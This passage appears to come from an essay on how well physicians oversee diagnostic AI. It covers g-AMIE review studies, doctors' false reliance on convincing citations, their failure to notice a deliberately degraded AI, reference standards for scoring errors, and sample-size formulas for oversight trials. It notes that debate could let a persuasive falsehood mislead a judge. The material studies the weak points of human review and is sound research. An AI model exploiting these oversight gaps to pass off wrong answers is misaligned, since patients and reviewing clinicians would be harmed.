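Google's version is g-AMIE, which Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. The system interviews a patient by text chat without giving medical advice. It then writes a clinical note with likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor sees both on one screen next to the transcript, can edit them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

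The researchers tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases with actors as patients. The 20 reviewing doctors had a median of 12 years' experience and did not know whether an AI system or a clinician had done the interview. Reviewing took about 60 percent as long as a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The doctors approved g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 cases.

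Independent doctors judged that their edits improved the diagnosis in 4 cases, made it worse in 13 and left its quality unchanged in 43. They also considered 26 of the messages inappropriately edited. When clinicians had done the interview, edits tended to improve the diagnosis. One reason for the difference may be that g-AMIE had already ranked the right disease first in 82 percent of cases, so a change was more likely to do harm. The reviewers also had no training for the task.

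The reviewing physicians were good at correcting statements in g-AMIE's note that did not match the conversation. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely. A doctor can catch this error by reading the transcript. But g-AMIE asked about only 64 percent of the warning signs on each case's checklist. The clinicians it was compared with asked about even fewer, and no one would expect a doctor to cover them all. Still, a reviewer can't learn from the transcript how the patient would have answered questions that were never asked.

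In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors in dermatology each answer 16 questions, then showed them an AI system's answers with the passages it cited. The doctors judged whether each passage supported the AI system's answer and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

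The table covers the decisions in which either the doctor or the AI system, but not both, was right at first.

| Who was right at first | Did a citation seem to support the AI's answer? | Decisions | Doctor right at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI system | Yes | 121 | 77% |
| AI system | No | 50 | 34% |
| Doctor | Yes | 23 | 35% |
| Doctor | No | 25 | 92% |

Doctors almost always resisted a wrong answer unless it came with a convincing citation, in which case they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. These numbers are small, and the citations may not fully explain the result, because doctors who already found the answer plausible may have been more willing to call a passage supportive.

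The AI system probably did better alone than the doctors did with its help. It was right on about 87.5 percent of the 192 questions that three doctors rated. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two randomised trials with similar results, in which doctors working with AI scored higher than doctors using conventional resources, but not clearly higher than the AI alone. In one, on treatment decisions, the doctors with AI also took longer. In an earlier randomised trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning.

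Physicians may also fail to notice when a system that used to be reliable gets worse. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI system whose accuracy the researchers lowered in steps from 90 percent to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to 58 percent. Since the AI was always wrong by the end, they must have rejected its answer more than half the time. But only six volunteered that it had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked. Having physicians form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, a common proposal for preventing overreliance, didn't help. In the last block, those physicians scored 52 percent and the others 65 percent.

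The results were much better in a trial of AI help with lung pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 observations in which pathologists saw the AI's prediction. The prediction was wrong in 120 of them, and in 12 cases a pathologist became less accurate by adopting a wrong prediction. Harm was rare mostly because the AI was rarely wrong. Pathologists can also examine the tissue themselves, while a doctor who gets a summary of a thousand studies can't check the evidence in an equivalent way.

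### How researchers know the right answer

To count errors, researchers need a reference standard, an independent finding against which they score each answer. Every kind has its own bias.

The most natural way to check a diagnosis is to wait for later confirmation. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE on 100 real patients before their clinic appointments. A physician watched each chat live and never had to stop one. Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis in each patient's record. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90 percent of cases, and its top three included it in 75 percent.

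However, the clinicians who saw these patients had received AMIE's list beforehand. If the list influenced what they wrote in the record, the score partly measures AMIE's agreement with itself. Also, if an AI system wrongly clears the 84-year-old woman, nobody scans her, and a small clot dissolves on its own, the system will appear correct in the record.

Autopsies can find diseases that nobody suspected while the patient was alive. But they cover only people who died, and usually a small and unrepresentative share of them, often those whose deaths puzzled their doctors. Error rates from autopsies therefore tend to be too high for patients in general. An autopsy may also find a clot that played no part in the patient's symptoms or death.

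Expert panels can assess any case, including treatment plans with no single right answer, but the experts may share the same mistakes. Experts also disagree, so some of the apparent harm from the doctors' edits to g-AMIE's notes may only reflect different preferences between two groups of doctors. In a test of debate, the panel should decide without reading the debate. Otherwise a persuasive falsehood could convince both the judge and the panel, and the researchers would count the judge's wrong verdict as correct.

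Published cases usually come with a firm diagnosis, but journals choose unusual ones. None of the patients in Microsoft's test was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. People who write up a case also know how it ended and tend to include the findings that turned out to matter. The gatekeeper reduces this problem by withholding findings until someone requests them, and by inventing plausible results for tests the article doesn't mention. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies found eight questionable ones, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

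A model may also have seen a published case, and its answer, in its training data. To check for this, Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. The panel did about as well on these as on the older ones, so memorisation probably doesn't explain its score. A system that searches the web might still find the published article for a new case, which is why the doctors in the study had to work without search engines.

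Chanda and colleagues wrote 998 questions from skin disease cases published in 2025 or later. Retrieval raised the accuracy of one model, Gemma 3, by 22.7 points on these questions and by 8.6 points on older exam questions. Memorised answers to the older questions might explain the difference, but those questions were also multiple choice, which makes them easier to answer without retrieval.

Exam questions have official answers, though some are probably wrong. Nguyen and colleagues flagged 192 of 11,094 Vietnamese questions as doubtful because at least 90 percent of the models' answers agreed on an option other than the official one. When notes contain planted errors, as in the BLUEmed test, researchers know what those errors are, but a note they label correct could still contain a mistake that its original author made.

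### How many judgments a test needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether debate raises doctors' accuracy from 75 to 85 percent. They randomly assign judgments to two arms, one with debate and one without. The usual formula for the number of judgments in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5 percent, which limits how often chance alone would produce a positive result. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, meaning that the study would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With 0.75 and 0.85, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.315 / 0.01, or about 250 judgments per arm. With only 60 per arm, the study would detect the difference just 28 percent of the time.

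These judgments have to be independent, which ten judgments by the same doctor are not, because some doctors are better than others. The standard correction multiplies the number of judgments by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of judgments per doctor and r is how strongly one doctor's results resemble each other. If each doctor judges ten cases and r is 0.05, the study needs about 360 judgments from 36 doctors in each arm. Having the same doctors judge cases under both conditions can reduce that number considerably.

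Testing safety takes far more patients. A trial needs about 765 patients with lung clots in each arm to distinguish a method that catches 97 percent of clots from one that catches 99 percent. If 15 percent of patients suspected of having a clot have one, each arm must enroll about 5,100 patients.

Oversight also becomes harder to test as AI systems improve. In the lung pathology trial, the AI was wrong in 2.3 percent of observations. At that rate, researchers would need about 11,000 observations to see how pathologists respond to 250 wrong answers. Planting errors requires far fewer observations, but researchers then have to choose the errors, which may be easier to spot than those a good AI system makes on its own.
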